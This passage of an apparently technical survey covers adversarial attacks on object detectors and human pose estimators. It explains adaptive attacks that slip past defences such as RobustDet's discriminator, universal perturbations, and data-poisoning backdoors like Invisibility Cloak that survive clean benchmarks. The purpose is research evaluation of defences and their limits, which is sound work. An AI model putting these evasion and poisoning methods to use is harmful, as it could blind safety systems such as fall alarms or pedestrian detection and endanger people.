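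These robust scores probably overstate how well the defended detectors withstand attack. Winter and colleagues tested them on the same set of attacks as before and don't describe recomputing the attacks on the new weights. The results suggest that they didn't. The YOLOv3 version trained on OSFD scored 73.5 on clean images and 73.9 under CAA at $\epsilon = 10$. A white-box attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so an attack fitted to this detector should not raise its score.

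If the attacks were fitted to the old weights, they were closer to transfer attacks when used on the defended detectors. When Li and colleagues attacked their best Faster R-CNN directly, its score fell from 69.7 to 32.2 on the same test images. The score of Winter and colleagues' OSFD-trained Faster R-CNN fell only from 74.5 to 67.4 under OSFD, with a similar maximum change per pixel. The two groups trained their detectors differently, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

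The version trained further on clean images kept its clean score of 75.8, but its score under EBAD at $\epsilon = 10$ rose from 22.0 to 48.7, even though it was never trained on attacked images. Winter and colleagues attribute the gain to the detector having adapted further to VOC's photographs. The attack may also have been less well suited to the new weights. Without this control, researchers would have attributed the improvement to adversarial training.

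### Defences that keep their clean score

RobustDet, the SSD-based detector that did slightly worse than ordinary SSD on COCO-O, seemed to avoid the drop in clean score that adversarial training causes on VOC. It adds a discriminator, which is meant to distinguish clean images from attacked ones so that the detector can process them differently. Its clean score was 75.4, less than a point below ordinary SSD's, and its developers reported 41.5 under attack.

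Li and colleagues downloaded the released detector and attacked it with the same budget of 8/255. It scored 0.7, worse than the 1.3 that SSD scored with no defence.

Li and colleagues had changed only the step size. RobustDet's developers had used steps as large as the whole budget, so an attack starting from an unchanged image could only change a colour value by −8, 0 or 8, on a scale of 0 to 255. Li and colleagues used steps of 2, which also allow changes such as −4 or 6. They found that the discriminator had learned to recognise only large perturbations, so attacks that took several small steps went undetected.

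An attack designed with the defence in mind is called an *adaptive attack*. If a defence raises an alarm when an image looks suspicious, the attacker can look for a change that fools the detector and keeps the alarm quiet:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L_{\text{detector}}(x+\delta) - \lambda\, A(x+\delta)$$

Here $A$ is the suspicion score the defence assigns to the image, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding the alarm. A high clean score shows only that the defence rarely interferes with ordinary photographs, not how hard this problem is, since a defence that did nothing would leave the clean score unchanged.

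The same thing has happened with defences for image classifiers. Defensive distillation trains one classifier to imitate the outputs of another. According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit et al., 2025), it cut the success rate of an attack from 95% to under 0.5% by making the gradients smaller by a factor of $10^{30}$. A computer may round gradients that small to zero, so the attacker can't use them to work out how to change the image. Changes that fool the classifier still exist, however, and in 2016 Carlini and Wagner got around the defence by computing their attacks from different quantities inside the classifier.

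Patch defences have a similar weakness. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested 11 defences against 13 patch attacks on 11 detectors, and adaptive attacks could substantially bypass the defences. Those that held up relatively well used complex or random models, or relied on properties that all patches share. Randomness makes an attack harder because the patch has to work for most of the random choices the defence could make.

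In the same benchmark, the AP of the attacked object was a much better guide to how well a defence worked than accuracy at locating patches, which was a poor one. A defence that finds the patch on the woman's coat and paints over it has still failed if the detector misses her.

Even without an adaptive attacker, results for one detector may not hold for another. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) tested SAC, a defence that outlines a patch and fills in the area. SAC's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.996 for spotting patches aimed at YOLOv8 but 0.000 for patches aimed at another detector, YOLOR. The YOLOR test used only 75 attacked images, but failure on all of them is unlikely to be due to chance.

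### What a certified defence guarantees

A *certified defence* comes with a proof that no attack of a stated kind can succeed on a given object. The proof covers adaptive attacks too, because it doesn't depend on how the attacker chooses the change. For the same detector, the same objects and the same permitted attacks, a certified score is therefore a lower limit:

$$S_{\text{certified}} \;\le\; \min_{\delta \in \Delta} S(\delta) \;\le\; S(\delta_{\text{attack}})$$

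Suppose a test set has 100 people, and a detector finds 80 of them in clean images. If the proof holds for 30, the certified recall is 30%. If the best known attack leaves 55 people detected, the recall against the best possible attack is between 30% and 55%.

DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker are certified defences against patches that hide objects. As Winter and colleagues describe it, DetectorGuard uses a separately trained robust classifier to scan every part of the image for objects. The system raises an alert if the classifier detects an object, such as a person, where the detector has drawn no box.

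DetectorGuard guarantees that no permitted patch can hide a certified object without causing an alert. The guard might learn that something is wrong without getting a box around the woman. The classifier can also cause false alerts on clean images, so DetectorGuard's developers have to choose how sensitive to make it. A more sensitive classifier can certify more objects but usually raises more false alerts.

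ObjectSeeker hides parts of the image, runs the detector on each masked copy, and combines the boxes. It doesn't require information about the patch's appearance or location, as long as one of the masks covers it. Suppose the patch is on the woman's coat. A mask over the lower part of the picture might remove the coat and the patch but leave her head and shoulders. If the detector still finds her in this copy, nothing printed on the patch can change that detection, because the mask has removed the patch.

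ObjectSeeker certifies the detection of a person against a patch at any position by checking that, for every position, some mask covers the whole patch and the detector still finds the person in the rest of the image. The check fails if the person is so small that every mask covering the patch also covers them. Large objects are therefore easier to certify than small ones, and patches far from the object are easier to defend against than patches on it.

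Both guarantees depend on the assumed size and number of patches. They also cover only patches that hide an object, not those that make the detector report an extra person or call a dog a cat.

*Fight Fire with Fire*, which proposes a rival defence, also tested these two defences on the patches aimed at YOLOv8 and YOLOR. DetectorGuard's F1 scores were 0.292 and 0.294, and ObjectSeeker's were 0.841 and 0.746. These are ordinary test results, not certified scores. The proofs cover only objects that pass the certification check, so a defence can have a valid proof and still miss many attacks, as the low scores show.

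For faint changes to the whole image, guarantees are much weaker. Li and colleagues noted in 2023 that certified methods for detectors worked only with "quite tiny perturbations". The first such method, by Chiang and colleagues, runs the detector on many copies of an image with random noise added and takes the median of each box coordinate. Let $\sigma$ be the strength of the noise and $r$ the largest change allowed to the attacker, measured as $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. The attacked median must then lie between the percentiles

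$$\Phi(-r/\sigma) \quad \text{and} \quad \Phi(r/\sigma)$$

of the coordinates from the noisy copies of the clean image, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $r = \sigma$, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles.

An attack that changes every colour value in a 640 by 480 image by 8/255 has $r = 960 \times 8/255 \approx 30$. To get even the 16th-to-84th range, the defender would need noise with $\sigma = 30$, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. No detector could find anything in such an image. With a more tolerable $\sigma = 0.25$, the same guarantee covers an average change of about 0.07 per value on the 0 to 255 scale.

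### Do accuracy and robustness have to conflict?

The drop in clean score after adversarial training may be unavoidable, or it may be a fault of current methods. In 2018, Tsipras and colleagues used an example much like this one to argue that it can be unavoidable.

Suppose a model has to decide whether a region contains a dog, and regions with and without dogs are equally common. The shape is a strong clue that points to the right answer 95% of the time. There are also 10,000 faint texture clues. Each one averages +0.03 for a dog and −0.03 otherwise, with random variation of standard deviation 1. Any single clue is almost worthless, but a model that adds them all up is right with probability

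$$\Phi\big(0.03 \times \sqrt{10{,}000}\big) = \Phi(3) \approx 99.9\%.$$

An attacker who can change each clue by up to 0.06 can turn every texture average from +0.03 to −0.03, which leaves the model that relies on texture right only 0.1% of the time. The change is too small to affect the shape clue, so a model that uses only shape is right 95% of the time with or without an attack. However, its clean accuracy is 4.9 points lower than the texture model's.

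A better way of combining the clues can't avoid the conflict. After the attack, an ordinary dog has the shape of a dog and the texture of something else. A clean region with a misleading shape but no dog has the same clues, so the model must produce the same output for both, even though only the first contains a dog.

Misleading shapes make up 5% of clean cases, so a model with 99% clean accuracy can get at most a fifth of them wrong. Under attack, it can therefore get at most about a fifth of the ordinary cases right, which limits its accuracy to $0.95 \times 0.2 = 19\%$.

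Yang and colleagues replied in 2020 that real photographs differ from this example, in which the attacker can make one class look exactly like the other. A change of 8/255 doesn't turn a clear photograph of a dog into a photograph of a cat. Suppose any two photographs from different classes differ by more than $2\epsilon$ in at least one colour value. Then a rule that gives every image the class of the nearest photograph is both accurate and robust, because an attacked image is at most $\epsilon$ from its original and therefore more than $\epsilon$ from every photograph of another class.

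Building this rule would require the set of all possible photographs, so nobody can do it. The argument proves that a perfect model exists, but not that any training method will find it from a limited number of examples. On this view, the drop in clean score comes from the training methods and the amount of data, and better methods or more data could shrink it.

Li and colleagues' results on VOC fit the reply fairly well. A robust backbone raised Faster R-CNN's clean score from 58.5 to 69.7 and its score under attack from 19.0 to 32.2, so at least half of the original 21.9-point loss in clean score was avoidable. The remaining 10.7 points may be unavoidable, or methods that researchers hadn't tried by 2023 might recover them.

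Detection may also include some cases where clean accuracy and robustness really do conflict. If a person in a dark coat differs from the night background by less than 16 on the scale of 0 to 255, an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8/255 can make the two match. The person is then invisible in the photograph, and a detector that still reported one there would also have to report people in empty darkness.

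## What do the 2D pose benchmarks measure, and how do pose estimators fare under attack?

Pose benchmarks measure how close a model's predicted keypoints are to the points people marked by hand on the same photographs. Pose estimators are about as vulnerable to attack as detectors. An attacker with full access to a model can make it misplace nearly every joint by changing the image so faintly that about half of viewers wouldn't notice. Some common pose tests also give the model the person's location, so their scores can't show whether an attack would make it miss the person altogether.

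### The datasets

Leeds Sports Pose (LSP), from 2010, has 2,000 photographs of people playing sports. Frames Labeled in Cinema (FLIC), from 2013, has about 5,000 frames from Hollywood films and labels only the upper body. Both are small by today's standards, and most researchers now use larger datasets.

| Dataset | Images | People | Keypoints per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSP | 2,000 | 2,000 | 14 |
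| FLIC | about 5,000 | about 5,000 | 10 |
| MPII | about 25,000 | over 40,000 | 16 |
| COCO keypoints | over 200,000 | 250,000 | 17 |
| CrowdPose | 20,000 | 80,000 | 14 |

MPII's images come from online videos of everyday activities. Its 16 keypoints are the ankles, knees, hips, wrists, elbows and shoulders, plus the pelvis, chest, neck and top of the head. COCO has the same 12 limb joints, but its other five keypoints are the nose, eyes and ears.

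Li, Wang and colleagues (2018) argued in *CrowdPose* that existing benchmarks didn't properly test crowded scenes, where one person's arm may cover another's shoulder. They selected their images from older collections, including MPII and COCO, so anyone who trains on those and tests on CrowdPose should check for photographs that appear in both.

### How pose models work

A *regression* model outputs the coordinates of each keypoint directly. For MPII's 16 keypoints, it outputs 32 numbers. DeepPose (2014), an early neural network for pose estimation, works this way.

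A *heatmap* model outputs a grid for each keypoint, with high values where the keypoint is likely to be. The highest value in the "left wrist" grid marks the predicted position of the left wrist. The training target is a grid with one blurred dot centred on the keypoint's true position.

Models also differ in how they handle several people, and *PoseBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes two main approaches. A *top-down* method first runs a person detector, then cuts out each box and looks for one set of keypoints inside it. A *bottom-up* method first finds every wrist, knee and other keypoint in the image, then groups them into people. Top-down methods are usually more accurate, while bottom-up methods are more efficient in crowds. Some newer models find the people and their keypoints in a single pass.

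An attacker can defeat a top-down method by attacking only its detector. If the detector draws no box around the woman with the dogs, the method won't run its pose model on her.

### PCKh

MPII's metric, PCKh, is the share of keypoints that land close enough to the true point. Let $d_i$ be the distance between the predicted and true positions of keypoint $i$, let $h$ be the size of the person's head, and let $v_i$ be 1 if the keypoint is visible and 0 otherwise. With the usual tolerance of half a head,

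$$\text{PCKh} = \frac{\sum_i v_i\,[d_i \le 0.5h]}{\sum_i v_i},$$

where the square brackets equal 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. MPII's scoring code takes the head size as 60% of the diagonal of the labelled head box.

If the woman's head size is 40 pixels, a wrist 19 pixels off counts as fully correct and one 21 pixels off counts as wrong. An attack that shifts every joint by 19 pixels might leave PCKh unchanged, even if the shift would confuse a gesture-recognition program. PCKh also applies the same tolerance to every joint, although a 19-pixel error is much more serious for the neck than for the hip.

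### OKS

COCO uses object keypoint similarity (OKS), which falls smoothly as the error grows and has a different tolerance for each joint. Mroczek and Kepski (2026), in *A Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Human Pose Estimation and Keypoint-Based Action Recognition*, give the formula as

$$\text{OKS} = \frac{\sum_i m_i \exp\!\left(-\dfrac{d_i^2}{2s^2\kappa_i^2}\right)}{\sum_i m_i}.$$

Here $m_i$ is 1 for keypoints that count toward the score and 0 for the rest. COCO counts every labelled keypoint, even if it is hidden in the photograph. The scale $s$ is the square root of the person's area in pixels, and $\kappa_i$ is the tolerance for joint $i$.

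COCO's organisers based the tolerances on 5,000 images in which several annotators had marked the same people. They measured how much the annotators typically disagreed about each joint, as a fraction of $s$, and set $\kappa_i$ to twice that. Annotators agree closely about eyes but much less about hips, which are usually under clothing.

Suppose a person covers 10,000 square pixels, so $s = 100$, and the model is off by 10 pixels. For the hip, $\kappa = 0.214$, and the similarity is

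$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{10^2}{2 \times 100^2 \times 0.214^2}\right) = \exp(-0.109) \approx 0.90.$$

The same error costs more at the wrist and far more at the eye:

| Keypoint | Annotators' typical disagreement | $\kappa$ | Similarity for a 10-pixel error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hip | 10.7 pixels | 0.214 | 0.90 |
| Wrist | 6.2 pixels | 0.124 | 0.72 |
| Eye | 2.5 pixels | 0.050 | 0.14 |

The similarity also depends on the person's size. If the person covered only 2,500 square pixels, the same wrist error would give a similarity of 0.27.

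### From OKS to average precision

COCO scores skeletons the same way as boxes, but with OKS in place of IoU. A skeleton counts as a hit if its OKS reaches the threshold, and COCO mAP is the mean AP over the same ten thresholds.

There is only one class, "person", so the loss of every person can't disappear into an average over 80 classes. But OKS averages over each person's keypoints, which can hide the loss of a single joint. If a model places all 17 keypoints perfectly on everyone and an attack moves both wrists far away, each person's OKS falls to 15/17, or 0.88. Every skeleton still passes eight of the ten thresholds (0.5 to 0.85), so mAP falls from 100 to 80. At a threshold of 0.5 alone, the score stays at 100, even though a system that checks whether people have their hands up would be useless.

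COCO also has no keypoint labels for people smaller than $32^2$ pixels, so its keypoint score doesn't cover the tiny figures that a camera high on a building would record.

### When the model already knows where the person is

The standard single-person test on MPII provides the rough centre and size of each person, which the researcher uses to crop the image. The model then outputs 16 points whatever the crop contains, because it cannot report that nobody is there.

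This is a sensible way to compare how well models locate joints, but it doesn't test whether they can detect people. If an attack would make a camera system miss the woman entirely, the MPII test would still give the model a picture centred on her, and PCKh would barely change as long as the attack barely moved her predicted joints. PCKh also doesn't penalise false alarms, because the test never runs the model on an empty stretch of pavement.

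The same limit applies to a top-down model on COCO if the researcher supplies ground-truth boxes, or boxes that a detector produced from the original images. To test whether an attack makes the pose system miss a person, the researcher also has to run the detector on the attacked images.

### White-box attacks on MPII

Apart from backdoors, the attacks on pose models in this literature alter the test images. Shah, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation*, attacked six models on MPII's validation images. They used single-step and multi-step gradient attacks, like those in the detector tests, and reported what share of its clean PCKh score each model kept.

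With a perturbation budget of 8/255, the least affected model kept about 75% of its PCKh score after a one-step attack and about 20% after ten steps. After 100 steps, every model had lost more than 95% of its score.

Shah and colleagues conclude that pose estimators are relatively robust compared with models that classify images or label pixels, which usually fail after far fewer attack steps. They acknowledge that PCKh's tolerance may account for part of the difference. Their result mainly shows that an attacker needs more computing time, which is a weak defence when 100 steps are enough.

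Heatmap models held up better under attack than regression models. For a fair comparison, Shah and colleagues built both on the same ResNet backbone. After a ten-step attack at 8/255, the heatmap version kept 17.3% of its PCKh and the regression version kept 6.8%, even though only the regression version had been pretrained on ImageNet. With the same pretraining, the heatmap version came close to the most robust of the six models, which kept 21.6%.

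A heatmap model can only place a joint inside the image, while a regression model can output coordinates anywhere. Shah and colleagues also point out that the regression loss is closely tied to PCKh, so an attack that raises the loss moves the predicted joints. Raising a heatmap model's loss may distort the heatmap without moving its highest point.

That second explanation suggests that part of the advantage comes from a poorly aimed attack. Heatmaps seem to slow attacks more than they prevent them. *Houdini* (2017) had already introduced an attack loss designed to follow the benchmark's metric. In one example, it lowered the PCKh of the Stacked Hourglass heatmap model from 81.25 to 0 in 55 steps. The survey *Vision-Based Human Pose Estimation via Deep Learning* (2023) cites an attack that cut an Hourglass model's score from 89.4 to 0.57.

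An attacker may also want the model to output a particular false pose. For each photograph, Shah and colleagues chose a target pose from another photograph, with no keypoint within tolerance of the real one. They measured PCKh against this target, so a high score meant a successful attack. With 100 steps at 8/255, the score reached about 90. An attacker could therefore make the model output a standing pose for a person who has fallen, which would defeat a fall alarm.

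The result depended on which outputs the attack aimed at. A Stacked Hourglass has several stages, and each produces a full set of heatmaps for the next to improve. In a shorter attack on the eight-stage version, PCKh measured against the attacker's target was 60.5 when the attack aimed only at the last stage and 73.0 when it aimed at all eight.

### Some joints are easier to move

The average PCKh conceals large differences between joints. This table gives the percentage of clean PCKh that remained for each joint after a many-step attack with no particular target:

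| Joint | Average of six models | Regression model (DeepPose) | Eight-stage Hourglass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neck | 35.4 | 17.5 | 45.5 |
| Head | 23.6 | 13.1 | 34.6 |
| Shoulder | 20.0 | 4.4 | 29.7 |
| Elbow | 12.8 | 2.4 | 20.7 |
| Wrist | 12.2 | 2.2 | 20.5 |
| Knee | 5.5 | 1.2 | 10.9 |
| Ankle | 4.8 | 0.6 | 8.8 |
| Hip | 3.1 | 4.4 | 3.0 |

Shah and colleagues suggest that the head is harder to attack than the arms and legs because of the training pictures. Researchers crop these around the person, so the head is nearly always in about the same place, while the arms and legs can be anywhere. The model learns to predict the head near the top of the picture, and it is hard for an attack to change that prediction.

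A system that identifies people by their gait depends on the joints that score worst here. The ranking of joints might differ under OKS, which allows the most error at the hips, unless the attack moves the hips too far for that tolerance to matter.

### One pattern for every photograph

Shah and colleagues also computed universal perturbations. At 16/255, these cut the models' PCKh to an average of 9.9% of its original value on photographs not used to compute them. Perturbations computed from 2,500 training images instead of about 26,000 still cut it to 18% of the original.

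When magnified, the patterns for heatmap models show what look like arms, legs and heads scattered across the picture. Models often gave nearly the same wrong skeleton for different photographs, and that skeleton roughly matched a figure in the middle of the pattern. The pattern for DeepPose shows no such body parts, perhaps because DeepPose is a regression model and doesn't search the image for each joint the way heatmap models do.

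The patterns transferred best between similar models. The one computed on the eight-stage Hourglass reduced that model's PCKh to 8.9% of its score before the attack. The same pattern reduced DLCM, which has the same kind of backbone, to 46.8% of its original score, and DeepPose to 74.2%.

These perturbations are easier to see than their use in research might suggest. Shah and colleagues showed 36 people 31 pairs of original and attacked photographs and asked whether they could tell the two apart. From the answers, they estimated that a random viewer had a 17% chance of noticing the change at a budget of 4/255, 48% at 8/255 and 78% at 16/255. The viewers saw the original next to the attacked version, so someone watching a camera feed would probably notice less often.

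Simple image processing appeared to weaken some attacks. The models kept 70–75% of their PCKh under a mirrored perturbation, compared with 5–10% under the original. But an adaptive attacker can compute the perturbation for the mirrored version, and the universal patterns worked equally well mirrored or not.

A change of a given size is easier to see in a clear sky than on a patterned shirt. *Local imperceptible adversarial attacks against human pose estimation networks* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) therefore presents a white-box attack that alters only selected pixels. The attack looks for the strongest change that stays within a limit based on human perception. It picks pixels greedily, taking the best available choice at each step, and uses the model's gradients to refine how strongly to change them. The paper reports effective attacks on three more recent models: the bottom-up HigherHRNet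 and DEKR, and the transformer ViTPose.

### Photographs with several people

On COCO, the model has to find the people itself, so an attack can make it miss people or detect ones who aren't there. Shah and colleagues attacked a bottom-up model, HigherHRNet, and a top-down one, HRNet with a Faster R-CNN detector, on the first 1,000 validation images. Without an attack, the models scored 63.0 and 70.5 mAP, respectively. The table shows their scores after a ten-step attack and how many people they detected per image.

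| Budget | Bottom-up: share of mAP kept | People reported | Top-down: share of mAP kept | People reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100% | 2.0 | 100% | 6.6 |
| 1/255 | 7.8% | 21.0 | 52.5% | 9.7 |
| 4/255 | 1.2% | 94.2 | 14.8% | 12.0 |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 119.0 | 7.0% | 12.3 |

The photographs contain about 2.3 people on average, but under attack at 8/255, the bottom-up model detected 119. Its heatmap for noses should have had a couple of dots but had them all over the picture. Both models also detected people in a photograph of giraffes where they had detected none before the attack.

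The mAP figures understate how strange this output is, because COCO's scoring code counts only the 20 person detections with the highest confidence in each image. Most of the 119 therefore have no effect on the score.

The table doesn't prove that top-down models are more robust. Shah and colleagues attacked the whole bottom-up model but only the detector in the top-down one, because the step that crops and resizes each box makes it difficult to compute gradients through both the detector and the pose estimator. An attack on both could only do more damage. Attacking the detector alone still cut the top-down system's score by 93%.

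### How much damage the supplied boxes hide

Mroczek and Kepski directly measured how much of the damage came from the detector. In their black-box attack on video, the attacker sees only the keypoints the model outputs, not its weights or confidences.

The attack starts by adding strong random noise to a frame, which usually disturbs the estimated pose. In each of 15 rounds, it tries 30 random variations of the noise and keeps the one that gives the lowest OKS between the estimated pose and the clean frame's estimated pose, so the attacker needs no human labels. The resulting noise is the starting point for the next frame. Each frame takes up to 902 queries to the model, or about 27,000 for one second of ordinary video, so the method isn't practical against a live camera.

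Mroczek and Kepski attacked four COCO-trained models on part of Penn Action, a collection of sports videos with 13 labelled keypoints per person. The mean OKS fell by 0.08 to 0.15. For a top-down model with a ResNet-50 backbone, it fell from 0.74 to 0.60, while random noise with the same budget lowered it only to 0.69. This model also lost the person an average of 16.3 times per video, up from 4.9.

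They then repeated the test with boxes that the attack couldn't affect. These are the falls in mean OKS for the two top-down models:

| Source of the person boxes | ResNet-50 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detector, run on attacked frames | 0.132 | 0.149 |
| Detector, run on clean frames | 0.054 | 0.085 |
| Human labels | 0.041 | 0.071 |

Using human-labelled boxes reduces the measured damage by 69% for ResNet-50 and 52% for MobileNetV2. An MPII-style test would have produced only the results in the bottom row.

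The wrong keypoints also caused errors in a second model, which recognises actions, such as a golf swing, from a sequence of skeletons. Its accuracy fell by between 6.2 and 13.9 percentage points. The largest fall, from 71.7% to 57.9%, was with the small version of YOLO-Pose, a model that finds people and keypoints in one pass. Random noise alone lowered accuracy to 65.3%, nearly half of that drop. The action model had not been trained on Penn Action, which may have made it more vulnerable to wrong keypoints.

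This attack does far less damage than the white-box attacks, and its changes to the image aren't especially subtle. The average change to each colour value was about 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, close to the maximum of 10. Mroczek and Kepski cite two other attacks from 2026, a white-box one that also uses OKS and one designed to transfer between pose models.

### Noise, blur and hidden joints

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *When Human Pose Estimation Meets Robustness*, applied the fifteen common corruptions to pose images to create COCO-C and MPII-C. HRNet-W32, a top-down heatmap model, fell from 74.4 mAP on COCO to 53.0 on COCO-C, and from 90.3 PCKh on MPII to 80.1 on MPII-C. It kept 71% of its score on COCO-C and 89% on MPII-C. MPII's looser metric probably explains much of the difference.

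The bottom-up HigherHRNet-W32 fell further on COCO, from 67.1 to 39.9, keeping only 59% of its score. But the comparison is uneven because the top-down models used ready-made person boxes, apparently drawn on clean photographs, while the bottom-up models had to find people in the corrupted ones.

The drop in score varied greatly with the type of corruption. In a test with human-labelled boxes, HRNet-W32 scored 76.6 on clean images, 71.8 with altered brightness and 18.8 with zoom blur, the streaks that appear when a lens zooms during the exposure.

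Wang and colleagues also proposed AdvMix, a training method in which one network blends altered copies of each training image to confuse the pose model, which then learns from the blended images. The method is "adversarial" in that the two networks compete, but the paper tests no attacks. AdvMix raised HigherHRNet's score on corrupted images from 39.9 to 45.4 and its score on clean images from 67.1 to 68.3, whereas training against attacks usually lowers the clean score.

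Training directly on four of the test corruptions gave less even results. HRNet's score rose from 56.2 to 65.6 on images with snow, one of the four, but fell from 57.1 to 52.2 on JPEG-compressed images, which weren't among them.

Ma and colleagues tested 60 models with ten corruptions. They also call their set of COCO images COCO-C, but its corruptions are different, so scores from the two papers aren't comparable. One of the new corruptions covers keypoints with blank masks of random size. These are some of their results on COCO:

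| Model | Type | Clean mAP | Corrupted mAP | Share kept | Masked mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViTPose, ViT-H | top-down, heatmap | 78.8 | 65.0 | 82.5% | 66.9 |
| Poseur, ViT-B | regression | 76.7 | 62.2 | 81.0% | 68.0 |
| ViTPose, ViT-B | top-down, heatmap | 75.8 | 59.5 | 78.6% | 62.9 |
| HRNet-W32 | top-down, heatmap | 74.9 | 56.3 | 75.2% | 62.6 |
| SimpleBaseline, ResNet-50 | top-down, heatmap | 71.8 | 52.3 | 72.8% | 59.1 |
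| DEKR, HRNet-W32 | bottom-up | 68.6 | 45.0 | 65.6% | 54.6 |

Models with higher clean scores also tended to keep a larger share of those scores on corrupted images, a correlation Ma and colleagues call strong. In one exception, larger input images raised SimpleBaseline's clean score from 71.8 to 73.1 but lowered its corrupted score from 52.3 to 51.2.

Regression does better here than in the attacks on MPII. Poseur, a regression model from 2022, beats ViTPose with the same ViT-B backbone on clean, corrupted and masked images. On masked images it also beats the much larger ViT-H version of ViTPose. Ma and colleagues suggest that regression models use more of the image to locate hidden joints. Poseur is also much more advanced than DeepPose, so it may not share the weakness that Shah and colleagues found in regression. Testing this would require attacking Poseur directly, because a good score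 on corrupted images is weak evidence of resistance to attacks. ViTPose, which has the best corrupted score in the table, is one of the three models that Liu and colleagues attacked with changes designed to be invisible.

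## Can a model with a hidden backdoor pass the benchmark?

A model with a hidden backdoor can pass the benchmark, because the benchmark scores it only on a fixed set of test images, and almost none of them contain the attacker's trigger. A backdoored pose model can locate joints on COCO as accurately as a clean model and still fail to locate the joints of anyone wearing a certain sticker.

### Why the clean score can't reveal a backdoor

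Let $T$ be the set of test images, $f(x)$ a model's output for image $x$, and $S(f)$ its clean score. The scoring code uses only the outputs for images in $T$, so for any two models $f$ and $g$,

$$f(x) = g(x) \text{ for every } x \in T \quad\Rightarrow\quad S(f) = S(g).$$

If no test photograph contains the sticker, an ordinary detector and a copy that ignores anyone wearing the sticker have the same mAP, the same AP for every class and the same TIDE results. Keeping the test labels secret, as VOC's organisers did, doesn't help, because the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the test images. Testing on a buyer's own private photographs can't reveal the backdoor either, unless the sticker happens to be in them.

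A few accidental triggers would hardly change this. Suppose five of COCO's 5,000 validation images contain something that sets off the backdoor, and the detector then misses every object in them. At an average of 7.4 labelled objects per image, it loses about 37 of 36,781 objects, or 0.1%. If the lost hits are spread evenly over the classes and the confidence ranking, AP shrinks by about the same proportion, so a score of 50 becomes

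$$50 \times (1 - 0.001) = 49.95.$$

Most papers round scores to one decimal place. The score could fall further if one of the five images showed one of the nine toasters, but nobody would take a drop of 0.1 or 0.2 points as a sign of an attack.

A common trigger is riskier for the attacker. COCO has many umbrellas, so a detector that missed people whenever an umbrella was in view would score noticeably lower on people. *CIS-BA* (2025), which builds triggers from the relative positions of objects, therefore also reports a false trigger rate, the share of trigger-free frames in which the backdoor still activates.

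### Invisibility Cloak

In *Invisibility Cloak*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) present what they describe as the first backdoor attack on pose estimation. They added a small patch to 100 training images, replaced the labels of those images, and trained each model in the usual way.

| Model | Type | Dataset and metric | Share of training set poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPose | regression | COCO, AP | 0.08% |
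| ChainedPredictions | heatmap | COCO, AP | 0.08% |
| HRNet | heatmap | MPII, PCKh | 0.4% |
| DEKR | bottom-up, several people | CrowdPose, AP | 0.5% |

A single-person pose model has no output that means nobody is there, so Zhang and colleagues designed three kinds of false label that don't look like a person. One puts every keypoint on the same spot, and another leaves the heatmaps empty. The third uses the average skeleton that an ordinary model produces for landscape photographs, and that skeleton doesn't have human proportions. As a baseline, they also tried a false label showing an ordinary human pose.

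Zhang and colleagues call the score on clean images *utility*. For all four models, it stayed close to the score of the same model trained without poisoned images, while the poses predicted for triggered people became dots or landscape skeletons. The program that receives the keypoints might discard a skeleton the size of a dot and miss the person, or it might stop the car anyway. They did not test the attack on a complete driving system.

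Their attack success rate is unusual because it is the benchmark's own metric, AP or PCKh, computed on triggered images with the attacker's false labels treated as correct. A rate of 60 therefore doesn't mean that 60% of people vanished. If a model puts all of a person's keypoints on the wrong spot, the person disappears from the output but the attack gets no credit. The baseline attack gets full credit for producing a realistic human pose, even though nobody has disappeared.

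Under this definition, the rate can also exceed the clean score, as it did for DeepPose and ChainedPredictions with the landscape label, presumably because reproducing one fixed skeleton is easier than finding a different pose in every photograph. That can't be the whole explanation, because the baseline also used one fixed pose and did worst. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the landscape skeleton is easy to learn because it resembles what the model already outputs after training on clean data.

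The attack did less well on DEKR, where it had to make everyone in the picture vanish, but it still clearly beat the baseline. When Zhang and colleagues varied the number of poisoned images from 0 to 500, success levelled off at about 100 images.

### Are more accurate pose models less vulnerable?

Zhang and colleagues compare models by dividing the attack success rate by the clean score of the unpoisoned model. This ratio was highest for DeepPose, then ChainedPredictions, then HRNet. Their clean COCO scores were in the opposite order, with DeepPose at 50.1, ChainedPredictions at 61.0 and HRNet at 75.8.

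I don't think this is good evidence. With three models, a perfect reverse order would occur by chance one time in six. The clean scores are also all for COCO, but the attack on HRNet was tested on MPII, which uses a different metric.

The ratio itself favours accurate models. Imagine an attack that works perfectly on both DeepPose and HRNet, with a success rate of 100. HRNet usually scores about 90 PCKh on MPII, so the ratios would be

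$$\frac{100}{50.1} \approx 2.0 \quad \text{for DeepPose}, \qquad \frac{100}{90} \approx 1.1 \quad \text{for HRNet}.$$

HRNet would look much less vulnerable even though the attacker controls both models completely.

The 100 poisoned images made up five times as large a share of MPII as of COCO. This is one difference that supports the claim, since it should have made HRNet easier to attack. A proper test would train many models on one dataset, with the same share of images poisoned, and count how many people each model fails to detect.

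### What the defences cost

Zhang and colleagues tried six defences, all designed for image classifiers. Five of them had these effects:

| Defence | Attack | Clean score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove suspicious training images | slightly weaker | mostly kept | retraining from scratch |
| Filter the trigger out inside the model | weaker | lower | extra clean data |
| Februus: find and repaint the trigger | weaker | lower | alters clean images too |
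| Fine-pruning: delete neurons that clean images don't use | much weaker | kept | clean images, long computation |
| Neural attention distillation: retrain under a cleaned "teacher" model | much weaker | almost fully kept | clean training images, double the training budget |

The sixth, STRIP, disturbs each image and flags it if the output stays the same. It achieved little, perhaps because the disturbance covered the tiny trigger.

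No defence removed the backdoor completely. The first and fourth defences both preserved the clean score, but only the fourth weakened the backdoor much, so the clean score is no more useful for checking a repair than for finding the backdoor. Several of these methods also need images that the defender knows to be clean, and a defender with enough of those could have trained on them in the first place.

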